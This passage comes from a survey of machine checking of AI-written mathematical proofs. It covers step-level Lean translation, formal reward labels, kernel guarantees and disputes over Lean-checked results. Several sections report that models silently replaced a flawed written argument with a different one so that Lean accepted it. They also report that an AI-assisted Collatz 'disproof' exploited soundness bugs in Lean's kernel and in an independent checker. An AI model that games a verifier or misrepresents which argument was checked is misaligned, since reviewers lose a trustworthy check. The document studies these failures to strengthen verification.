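Even when a step is translated perfectly, the prover may be too weak to prove it or may run out of attempts. Lean's library may also lack a definition that a step needs, which is common in research mathematics. The step then can't be translated unless the translator writes the definition itself, which it may get wrong.

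A failed attempt to prove a step gives very little information about whether the step is correct. A counterexample is much stronger evidence of an error, although it may also result from a missing premise.

### A Lean statement for every step

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, gave each step of a finished solution one of four verdicts:

- The step needs no check, because it only repeats or summarises something.
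- The translation failed.
- The prover proved the translated step.
- The translation worked, but the prover found no proof.

A Llama model wrote solutions to 500 competition problems, containing 43,652 steps in total. GPT-4o had up to three attempts to translate each step and turned 30,809 of them (70.6%) into statements that Lean could read. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a prover with 7 billion parameters, then had up to 16 attempts at each statement and proved 25,017 of them (81.2%). The prover therefore verified 57% of all steps, though some of the rest needed no check.

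Some statements can express more than a calculation. For example, one solver claimed that |x + 4|·|x − 1| + |x + 4|·|x + 5| is zero if and only if x = −4. The Lean version and its proof cover both directions.

Whether Lean accepts a step can still depend on how the translator reads the problem. In another example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% reduction, and the step concludes that the original price was $36. GPT-4o gave Lean the premise that the sale price is 0.4 times the original, from which $36 follows. Suppose a solver had instead misread "60% off" as 60% of the original price and concluded that the shirt originally cost $24. If the translator had copied that misreading into the premise, Lean would have accepted a proof of $24. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, rated 18.6% of the translated statements as poor matches for their steps.

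Liu and colleagues also compared the prover's verdicts with whether each solution's final answer was right. Solutions with the right answer supplied 40.4% of the steps that the prover failed on and 56.7% of the steps it proved. This is an indirect test, because a solution with a wrong answer usually contains many correct steps. But the gap is far too small for a failed proof to count as a detected error. If 5% of the translated steps were wrong and the prover failed on all of them, nearly three-quarters of its failures would still be on correct steps.

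For this reason the system doesn't reject a solution over one failed proof. A tiny neural network takes only the sequence of verdicts as input and predicts whether the final answer is right. The system weights that prediction, multiplies it by an ordinary PRM's score, and picks the solution with the highest combined score out of five.

| Method of choosing | Llama 3.1, MATH-500 | DeepSeek-Math, MATH-500 |
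|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5% | 39.3% |
| Verdict sequence alone | 55.1% | 48.2% |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM alone | 58.1% | 49.7% |
| PRM and another neural reward model | 59.6% | 50.1% |
| PRM and verdict sequence | 60.0% | 52.4% |

The verdicts contain useful information, since a network given only the verdicts beats a majority vote. Their advantage over adding another neural scorer is small for Llama 3.1 and larger for DeepSeek-Math. All these figures measure how often answers are right, and the small network was also trained on right answers, so the figures don't show how many invalid steps the system catches.

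### Formal tools as a source of labels

Translation errors disappear if the solver writes in a formal language from the start. Kamoi and colleagues' method, FoVer, uses this idea to produce training data for PRMs. They had small language models write formal solutions to logic puzzles and formal proofs of the answers to grade-school word problems. Z3 checked each step of the logic solutions, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked each step of the proofs. The resulting dataset has 40,000 steps, half labelled correct and half labelled wrong.

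Unlike Monte Carlo labelling, FoVer needs only one model call per solution, with further calls if the solution's format is invalid, and its labels don't depend on whether a solver can finish the problem. However, the labelled steps look nothing like the ordinary text that the PRM will later score.

The training transferred surprisingly well to ordinary text. On *ProcessBench*, Kamoi and colleagues measured the probability that a PRM gives a randomly chosen correct step a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Training on the formal steps raised it from 67.4% to 77.3% for a Llama model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for a Qwen model. But they compared each model only with its untrained version, so we can't tell from this test whether formal labels are better than human ones. When the PRMs chose the best of seven solutions, mathematical accuracy rose by less than two percentage points.

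Formal training can also make a PRM too strict. One problem is to find the whole number x for which 3/5 < x/7 < 7/9. A step in the solution gives 4.2 < x < 5.44, rounding the upper limit from 5.444…, which doesn't change the answer of 5. The untrained Llama model scored this step 1.00, and the trained one scored it 0.68.

*GroundedPRM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps ordinary solutions and uses a program to translate each step into a query for an external tool such as Wolfram Alpha, an online calculator that accepts mathematical questions. In one solution, a model added nine quiz scores, 50 + 80 + 80 + 60 + 40 + 90 + 100 + 70 + 60, and got 570, which is the sum without the last score. The correct total is 630. GPT-4o approved the step, but checking it with the calculator revealed the error.

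The system labels a step by combining the tool's verdict with the results of a second check, in which it explores many continuations in a tree and checks their final answers. Striking out the sixes in 16/64 would probably still pass both checks, because the result, 1/4, is correct even though the method is invalid.

A PRM trained on 40,000 of these labels scored 39.7 on *ProcessBench*, while Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 31.5 with ten times as much data. But the PRM trained on PRM800K and GPT-4o both did much better, and *GPRM* (2026) reports a score of 71.5 for the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Catching arithmetic slips evidently isn't enough to find most of the errors in competition solutions.

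### Solvers that act while a model reasons

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step before the model writes the next. A model divides the step into its context (given facts and earlier conclusions), an explanation and a conclusion. The explanation contains the step's unstated assumptions, such as "a father is a parent". The three parts are then translated for a solver, which tests whether the conclusion follows from the context and explanation.

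The score of a step combines two parts:

$$\text{score} = \lambda F + (1 - \lambda) V$$

$F$ is 1 if the premises come from the problem or from acceptable common knowledge and don't contradict one another, and 0 otherwise. Contradictory premises are ruled out because any conclusion follows from them. $V$ is 1 if the conclusion follows from the premises, and 0 if the premises imply its opposite or if repeated attempts at translation fail. An undecided step gets partial credit because it may be valid but too hard for the solver.

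The step "x² = 2x, so x = 2" seems to fall among the undecided steps, because the premise implies neither x = 2 nor x ≠ 2. An invalid step can therefore receive the same partial credit as a valid one that the solver couldn't finish checking.

If the step's score or the running average is too low, the model receives a short description of the failure and rewrites the step. Hu and colleagues tested this with seven models on eight sets of problems in logic and everyday reasoning, not mathematics. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%.

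Accuracy didn't always improve when more steps passed the solver's checks. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that failed the checks fell from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%. On another set, ProofWriter, GPT-5-nano answered every question correctly without the method, although 25% of its steps failed the checks. Some of those steps may have been invalid, but many were probably sound and the translator or solver couldn't handle them.

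In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use checked proofs as a training reward. The model gets some facts and a statement and has to decide whether the statement is true, false or unknown. For example, if all cats are animals and Tom is a cat, then "Tom is an animal" is true and "Tom is black" is unknown. The model writes three arguments for every statement: one that the statement is true and one that it is false, each with a Lean proof, and one explaining why the facts prove neither.

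To the single advantage that GRPO gives the whole response, VeriLogic adds a separate one for each line of argument:

$$A_{\text{token}} = A_{\text{response}} + \lambda A_{\text{path}}$$

The first term depends on the final answer and the format. The second depends on whether that line of argument reaches the right verdict, whether Lean accepts its proof, and whether it agrees with the final answer. A good proof can therefore earn credit even when the response's final answer is wrong.

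The argument for "unknown" has no proof to check, so it earns no reward from Lean. Failing to prove either side doesn't fill the gap, since the model may just be bad at writing proofs. A logic solver could settle such cases by finding one situation that fits the facts and makes $P$ true, and another that makes it false. (Tom could be black or white.)

When the trained model answers a question, Lean classifies each proof attempt as a success, an error or an incomplete proof worth continuing. The model can make up to three repairs using Lean's messages, and if none works, it gives its original answer. Average gains over the strongest alternative on six logic benchmarks were 1.83% for Qwen3-8B, 6.39% for Qwen3-4B and 5.00% for Llama-3.1-8B.

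| System | What becomes formal | What decides | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Each step of a finished solution | Lean | Four possible verdicts per step, then a score for the solution |
| FoVer | The solver's own output, written formally from the start | Z3 or Isabelle | Right and wrong labels for training a PRM |
| GroundedPRM | Each step, as a query | Wolfram Alpha, plus a check of final answers | Labels and short explanations for training a PRM |
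| LogicTrack | Each new step, before the next one | A logic solver | A score, and feedback if the model has to try again |
| VeriLogic | The facts, the statement and two proofs | Lean | Whether each proof is valid |

### Rewriting a proof into self-contained claims

Translating research mathematics into Lean can take experts months or years. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* uses the structure of a formal proof but keeps the steps in ordinary mathematical English, and a language model checks them instead of Lean's kernel. The method can therefore cover any written proof, but it loses the kernel's guarantee that an accepted proof is correct.

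A model first rewrites the proof as a series of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument for that conclusion. Modules may use one another's conclusions, but not circularly. The model is told not to repair the proof while rewriting it, and separate model calls compare every module with the original. Another call then checks each module on its own, assuming the conclusions it cites are correct. Finally, a model called the calibrator decides which objections are valid and traces them back to steps in the original proof.

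In a solution to a 2024 IMO problem, one proposition shows that a set S can't contain both a number d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample, since it contains no such pair but has numbers of both signs. The two passages are far apart in the full solution, but the check of the lemma puts the proposition's exact wording next to the argument that misuses it.

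The researchers compared the rewriting method with a critic that reads the whole solution and labels each step, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. On the competition solutions in *Hard2Verify*, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight readings, but the rewriting method wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps per solution.

The gain looks larger on research mathematics, but the sample is small. The researchers ran both methods with the stronger GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs from the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research. Expert referees had identified 24 errors in these proofs. In a single reading, the rewriting method found 66% of the errors and direct judging found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Roughly three-quarters of each method's objections were correct. Further readings raised the rewriting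 method's detection rate to 71% and barely changed the rate for direct judging.

They also collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later disclosed. The rewriting method again found more of these errors and raised fewer objections that didn't match any of them, but both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors even after eight readings. Some of the unmatched objections may be correct, since authors can disclose only the errors they know about.

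In ablations on *Hard2Verify*, a critic that read the rewritten proof in one go did better than one that read the original, so the rewriting helps by itself. Splitting the work does not help by itself. A critic that judged each original step in a separate call, with the full solution as context, needed six readings and about 56 calls to find as many errors as direct judging found in one call. Without the calibrator, the method did worse than direct judging, presumably because the calls that check single modules raise many objections to trivial issues and to faults that the rewriting introduced.

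### Expanding each step until it holds or breaks

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* also stays in ordinary language. Its system tries to write out every deduction in finer steps, keeping the proof's original route, instead of looking for errors directly. It sorts the statements a deduction needs into three groups: those from the proof itself, results from outside it, and routine background such as arithmetic.

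The usual proof that √2 is irrational contains the line "a² is even, so a is even". The proof itself supplies the facts that a is a whole number and that a² is even, but the step also relies on the outside result that any whole number with an even square is even. The system can't simply call this result well known, and has to cite a precise source or prove it, for example by noting that the square of an odd number 2m + 1 is 4m² + 4m + 1, which is odd.

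Every deduction starts as *open*. It becomes *verified* when the expansion is complete and every outside result has support. It becomes *flawed* only if the system can identify a specific false statement, invalid inference or misused theorem. It returns to open if a second check finds that the objection was only a quibble about wording. Failure to complete a deduction doesn't count as a flaw, but after five attempts in a row without progress, the system rejects the whole proof, as it would for a flawed step.

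The test used 21 proofs of problems from the first round of First Proof. The other methods in the table asked a model to find errors in the usual way. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, strict instructions | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
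| Codex 5.4, expanding every deduction | 8 | 10 |

One invalid proof got past all three other methods every time. It relied on a general rule about how the Euler characteristic, a topological quantity, behaves when one space covers another several times over. The rule fails for some infinite spaces, including the kind in the proof. When the system expanded the deduction, it had to state the rule as an outside result and look for support for it.

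The three valid proofs that the system rejected relied on conventions of their fields. Two divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which specialists assume are positive, although the stated conditions allow them to be zero. The third assumes a property that authors in its field attribute to the groups in question by default. The system accepted this proof when given a reference solution to the problem.

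Expanding every deduction gave the right verdict on 18 of the 21 proofs, as did checking one sentence at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right with a single prompt asking it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. That result may reflect exposure to the published solutions, whereas the main experiment discarded and repeated any run whose logs mentioned First Proof. With so few proofs, the main evidence for expansion is the one bad proof that the other three methods kept accepting.

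### Coverage, cost and errors compared with critics

A critic can give a verdict on every step of a solution in a single call. Rewriting the solution into modules also covers every step, but it takes more calls. A typical *Hard2Verify* solution becomes about ten modules, and checking it once takes roughly 22 calls, most of them short: one to rewrite the solution, ten to compare the modules with the original, ten to check them and one to sort the objections. Safe averaged about eight calls for each step it translated, or 80 for a solution with ten such steps, and many steps still ended without a proof. Its translator and prover both date from 2024. Newer models write Lean far better, so with them Safe should need fewer calls and leave fewer steps unproved.

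Formal checking and critics also make different kinds of errors. When Lean accepts a proof of a translated step, the translated claim follows from its stated premises, but the translation may not match the original step. In 2025, nearly a fifth of Safe's formal statements matched their steps poorly. A critic can misjudge the mathematics itself, as GPT-5.5 did when it accepted about a quarter of the invalid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. These rates measure different things on different material, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

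Formal checks take very little compute once the translation exists, so they are useful as a first filter. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* runs a symbolic check on the candidates for a solver's next step and sends only those that pass to a PRM. If the check removes a share $\rho$ of $k$ candidates and the PRM uses compute $C$ per candidate, the compute needed for scoring falls from $kC$ to $(1 - \rho)kC$. But a filter that treats "no verdict" as a failure will also discard correct steps, and the hardest steps are the most likely to get no verdict.

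## What a machine-checked proof says about the written steps

Checking a solution in Lean one step at a time leaves a gap wherever a step lacks a translation or a proof. A complete Lean proof has no such gaps, because the kernel checks every inference in it. If the kernel accepts them all, the theorem holds. The written proof published beside the code isn't part of the kernel's input, so the kernel's acceptance doesn't show that the written steps are correct, though people often assume it does.

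### What the kernel checks

In Lean, every statement is a *type*, and a proof of it is an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each, and a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the claimed type, much as an ordinary programming language checks that nobody adds a number to a name. This takes no mathematical insight, so the kernel can be small. Lean can also export a proof for other programs to check, according to slides by its creator, Leonardo de Moura (*Lean*, 2026).

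The guarantee holds only if the proof doesn't contain the placeholder `sorry` and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Without the limit on axioms, anyone could add the desired theorem as a new axiom and "prove" it in one line.

If both conditions hold, every step of the formal proof is valid. The steps of the written proof may be different ones.

### A wrong proof that comes back right

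In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) start with the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. In a deliberately wrong proof, they factorise the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claim that both factors are non-negative. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and x − 1 is negative when x < 1. At x = 0, the wrong product is −1 but the polynomial is 1.

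They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model used the right factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the proof. A user who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the written proof was right. A computer algebra system would have been more useful here, because it would have shown that (x − 1)(x + 1)² expands to x³ + x² − x − 1, which is a different polynomial.

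A model can also change a correct argument when translating it into Lean. For a real symmetric matrix A with entries $a_{ij}$, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal, so that the sum becomes a sum of squared eigenvalues. The model's Lean proof skips the change of basis and uses $a_{ij}a_{ji} = a_{ij}^2$. Both proofs are valid, but Lean checked only the second.

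These changes result from how models usually produce Lean proofs. The model drafts a proof using the written argument as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. The only test is whether the code proves the theorem. If the written argument is wrong, a faithful translation can never pass, so the model has to find a different argument. The incentive is the same as with an outcome reward, except that the theorem replaces the final answer.

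### Four derivatives or five

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. It released the paper with Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the code with the paper and found that they differ.

One mismatch concerns a lemma about functions F on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. The lemma bounds $N^{-1}F$, the result of undoing a certain derivative $N$. Write $\|G\|_r$ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions are

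$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_m \le C_m \|F\|_{m+4}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_m \le K_m \|F\|_{m+5}$$

Both proofs split F into waves, each with a frequency k given by two whole numbers. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency k has size at most a constant times $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$. Undoing $N$ can multiply this by about $1+|k|$, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by about $|k|^m$, which leaves $(1+|k|)^{-3}$. The number of frequencies of size about r is roughly proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof instead uses an auxiliary lemma that produces the exponent −4, which requires one more derivative.

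The Lean estimate is weaker because it requires more of F. It is evidently enough to prove the theorem, since the Lean proof is complete. The kernel didn't check the paper's estimate, but that estimate also looks right, because the calculation above is short enough to check by hand.

The other mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of the equations are the same. The paper bounds a term involving the pressure by a quantity that measures the difference between the two velocities. The Lean proof uses different inequalities, and its bound also involves the gradient of that difference. If the two solutions are the same, the paper's inequality is trivially true because both sides are zero, but the paper can't justify the step this way because it uses the inequality to prove that the solutions are the same.

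Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper contains an error. In the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen accepts that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This would explain the mismatches without either proof being wrong, but it would also confirm the critics' main point, that the kernel checked a different proof from the one mathematicians are reading.

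### Why no translator can always be faithful

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translation in general. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial $p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k)$ with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the least natural number n for which $p = 0$ has no solution in natural numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is trivial if r exists, but if $p = 0$ has a solution for every n, neither N nor r exists.

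For example, let p be x₁ + x₂ − n. Every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so r doesn't exist. A natural Lean version of the remark still compiles, because Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. In the code, N is therefore 0 and r is 1, so the remark about a nonexistent r becomes a true statement about the number 1.

A faithful translator would have to know whether r exists. Even for a single n, no algorithm can always decide whether there is a solution, as was proved in answer to Hilbert's problem about whole-number equations. With an oracle that answered every question of that kind, one could test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first n without a solution. If there is no such n, the search never ends. With at least nine unknowns, no algorithm can always decide in advance whether the search will end, even with the oracle's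 help. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there is" produce still harder problems, without limit. This is what the paper means when it calls faithful translation harder than any computational problem.

The theorem assumes a translator that must always either translate the text faithfully or report that the text can't be translated. It doesn't cover a translator that may reply "I don't know" or ask the author whether r exists. A translator could also add "if such an n exists" as a premise, which is arguably the textbook's intended meaning. Like Richardson's theorem about comparing answers, the result rules out a perfect tool but gives little indication of how often a good one would fail on ordinary papers.

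### Code without a text, and texts without code

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and has no conventional written version. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge thinks a printed proof would be too long for anyone to check.

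With no written proof, text and code cannot disagree, but mathematicians have no argument to learn from until someone extracts one. Mint reports in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge admits he presented the proof before mastering the mathematics around it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since published a draft that explains the methods. Such an explanation translates code into prose, and Bastounis and colleagues point out that this translation needs its own check for faithfulness.

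Only about 45% of the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 came with any Lean code, according to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts without Lean code because of a sign error. A complete Lean proof of the same theorems would have exposed a sign error that mattered. Three withdrawals out of roughly 400 manuscripts is a low rate, but it includes only the errors that someone has found.

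Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main result is proved, either. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than this, and it seems to have published some of the code before the formalisation was complete.

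In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results that Lean has verified, but considers this an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument and convinced himself. Lean's kernel can establish that a theorem is true without giving any reader a reason they understand.

### Four questions about a Lean-checked theorem

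Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before anyone trusts the claim that Lean has checked a theorem, especially if a model wrote the code. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

| Question | What can go wrong | The Riemann hypothesis proof |
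|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | The code states a different theorem | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | The code has errors, or is too large for an ordinary computer | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | The code proves something that only looks like it | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement |
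| Is the proof valid? | A bug in the kernel lets a false proof through | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof |

Compiling the code can be a serious obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He made no claims about the proof until the company lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

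Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also published a record of his own check of the Riemann hypothesis proof. All 175,187 modules compiled and passed the kernel, and the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

### Whether the formal theorem is the intended one

Buzzard gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and cannot be proved, even though it compiles.

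People tend to notice a mistake that makes a statement false, because nobody can prove the statement. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. For example, if a theorem about a, b and c required them to be negative natural numbers, it would be true only because no such numbers exist.

A person can rule out such mistakes in a short statement by reading it. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that this takes far less work than checking hundreds of pages of argument, but warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports that about 10 hours of classes were enough to learn to check with confidence that Lean versions of his own papers were correct.

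Some statements are much longer than they look because they depend on definitions that Mathlib doesn't have. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on over 10,000 extra lines. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right. That seems reasonable, since a wrong definition of one group would probably leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false.

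Using models to check the definitions and statements is not always enough. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into 45,000 Lean declarations, with other models doing most of the faithfulness checks. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta reported that 56% of that book's target statements were done, but the user couldn't find one without a fatal error. This is one reader's judgement of one book, and the models are now several generations old by the field's pace.

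A formal statement can also match what its writers intended but not what others asked for. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code but withheld the 1,147-page written proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post by Peter Woit, objects that the code proves only a weak form of existence. Under the official description of the prize problem, this form counts only if the solver also proves further properties of the theory. A proof checker can't settle that dispute, because it is about which statement has to be proved to solve the prize problem.

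### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it, but the proof was bogus because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

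De Moura explained the bug in a postmortem, which skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean users can define a type by listing the ways to build its members, and some of these definitions have a parameter that none of the members use. When one such type was nested inside another, the kernel dropped the unused parameter from an internal copy of the definition, and so never checked the value supplied for it. Someone could supply a value of the wrong type and derive a contradiction, and from that the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

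On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released the corrected version the same day (Lean release notes, 2026).

A proof written in good faith would be very unlikely to trigger the bug, because in normal use another part of Lean checks the definition first and catches the wrong type. A program can only get past that check by sending the definition straight to the kernel.

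More worrying, the disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda checked the spot that Lean's kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

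Independent checkers protect well against accidental errors, since two programs are unlikely to fail on the same honest proof. They protect less well when a model searches for anything that both will accept. The choice of checkers matters too. Lean4lean, a third checker, shared the Collatz bug because its developers had copied the relevant part from the official kernel. Lean's release notes describe another bug for which the situation was reversed, with nanoda accepting the bogus proof and lean4lean probably safe. (Not every bug is in the kernel: Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in a function for cutting up text.)

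The checks on the Riemann hypothesis proof addressed this danger. The communities exported the proof first so that malicious code in the Lean files couldn't interfere with the checking. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Those proofs must be checked too, but for a false proof to pass now, several programs with different designs would have to accept it.

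### Linking the text to the code

None of Buzzard's four questions concerns the written proof. Someone has to match the code to the written proof piece by piece to find out whether the code supports it.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) formalises a paper one statement at a time. One model splits the paper into definitions, lemmas and theorems, and records their dependencies. Another reviews each statement and its proof, and consults the author when the text has more than one sensible reading. The system then writes and proves the statements in Lean, and links each piece of code to the statement it formalises. It usually includes results the paper cites from elsewhere as explicit assumptions.

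The developers tried the system on one of their own papers, about estimating the effect of a treatment on extreme events. Five of the paper's seven results didn't hold as printed. In one proof, a step replaced one average with another, which requires an assumption missing from the paper. The reviewing model found a counterexample in which the paper's formula gives 3/2 but the true value is 3/4. The developers accepted a weaker version of the result, and all seven revised results now have Lean proofs. The model found these errors in the ordinary text before the Lean stage began, so much of the benefit came from its review and not from Lean's proof checker.

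Links between statements would have made one of the Navier–Stokes mismatches easy to spot, because the four derivatives appear in the statement of a lemma. Even with these links, readers could easily have missed the other mismatch, because the pressure inequality appears only inside a proof. Authors can reduce this problem by giving important intermediate results their own formal statements. Taylor describes using Lean for such "checkpoints" in papers of over 100 pages, which typically divide into five or six largely separate parts.

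Coquand (2026), in *Unit*, compares proofs at a finer level. Unit is a separate proof checker that reports which definitions it had to *open*, meaning replace with their contents, to check each part of a proof. In the proof that √2 is irrational, for example, a reader has to open the definition of "even" to write a as 2m. A person can compare this report with the places where the text uses a definition. If the checker opened a definition that the text doesn't mention, the formal proof may follow a different route, or the text may omit a detail. The method requires an unusually precise written proof.

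Matching reports don't prove that the arguments match, as Coquand acknowledges. This method would probably miss the misfactored cubic, because the wrong proof and the corrected one use the same few concepts and differ only in which factor is squared.
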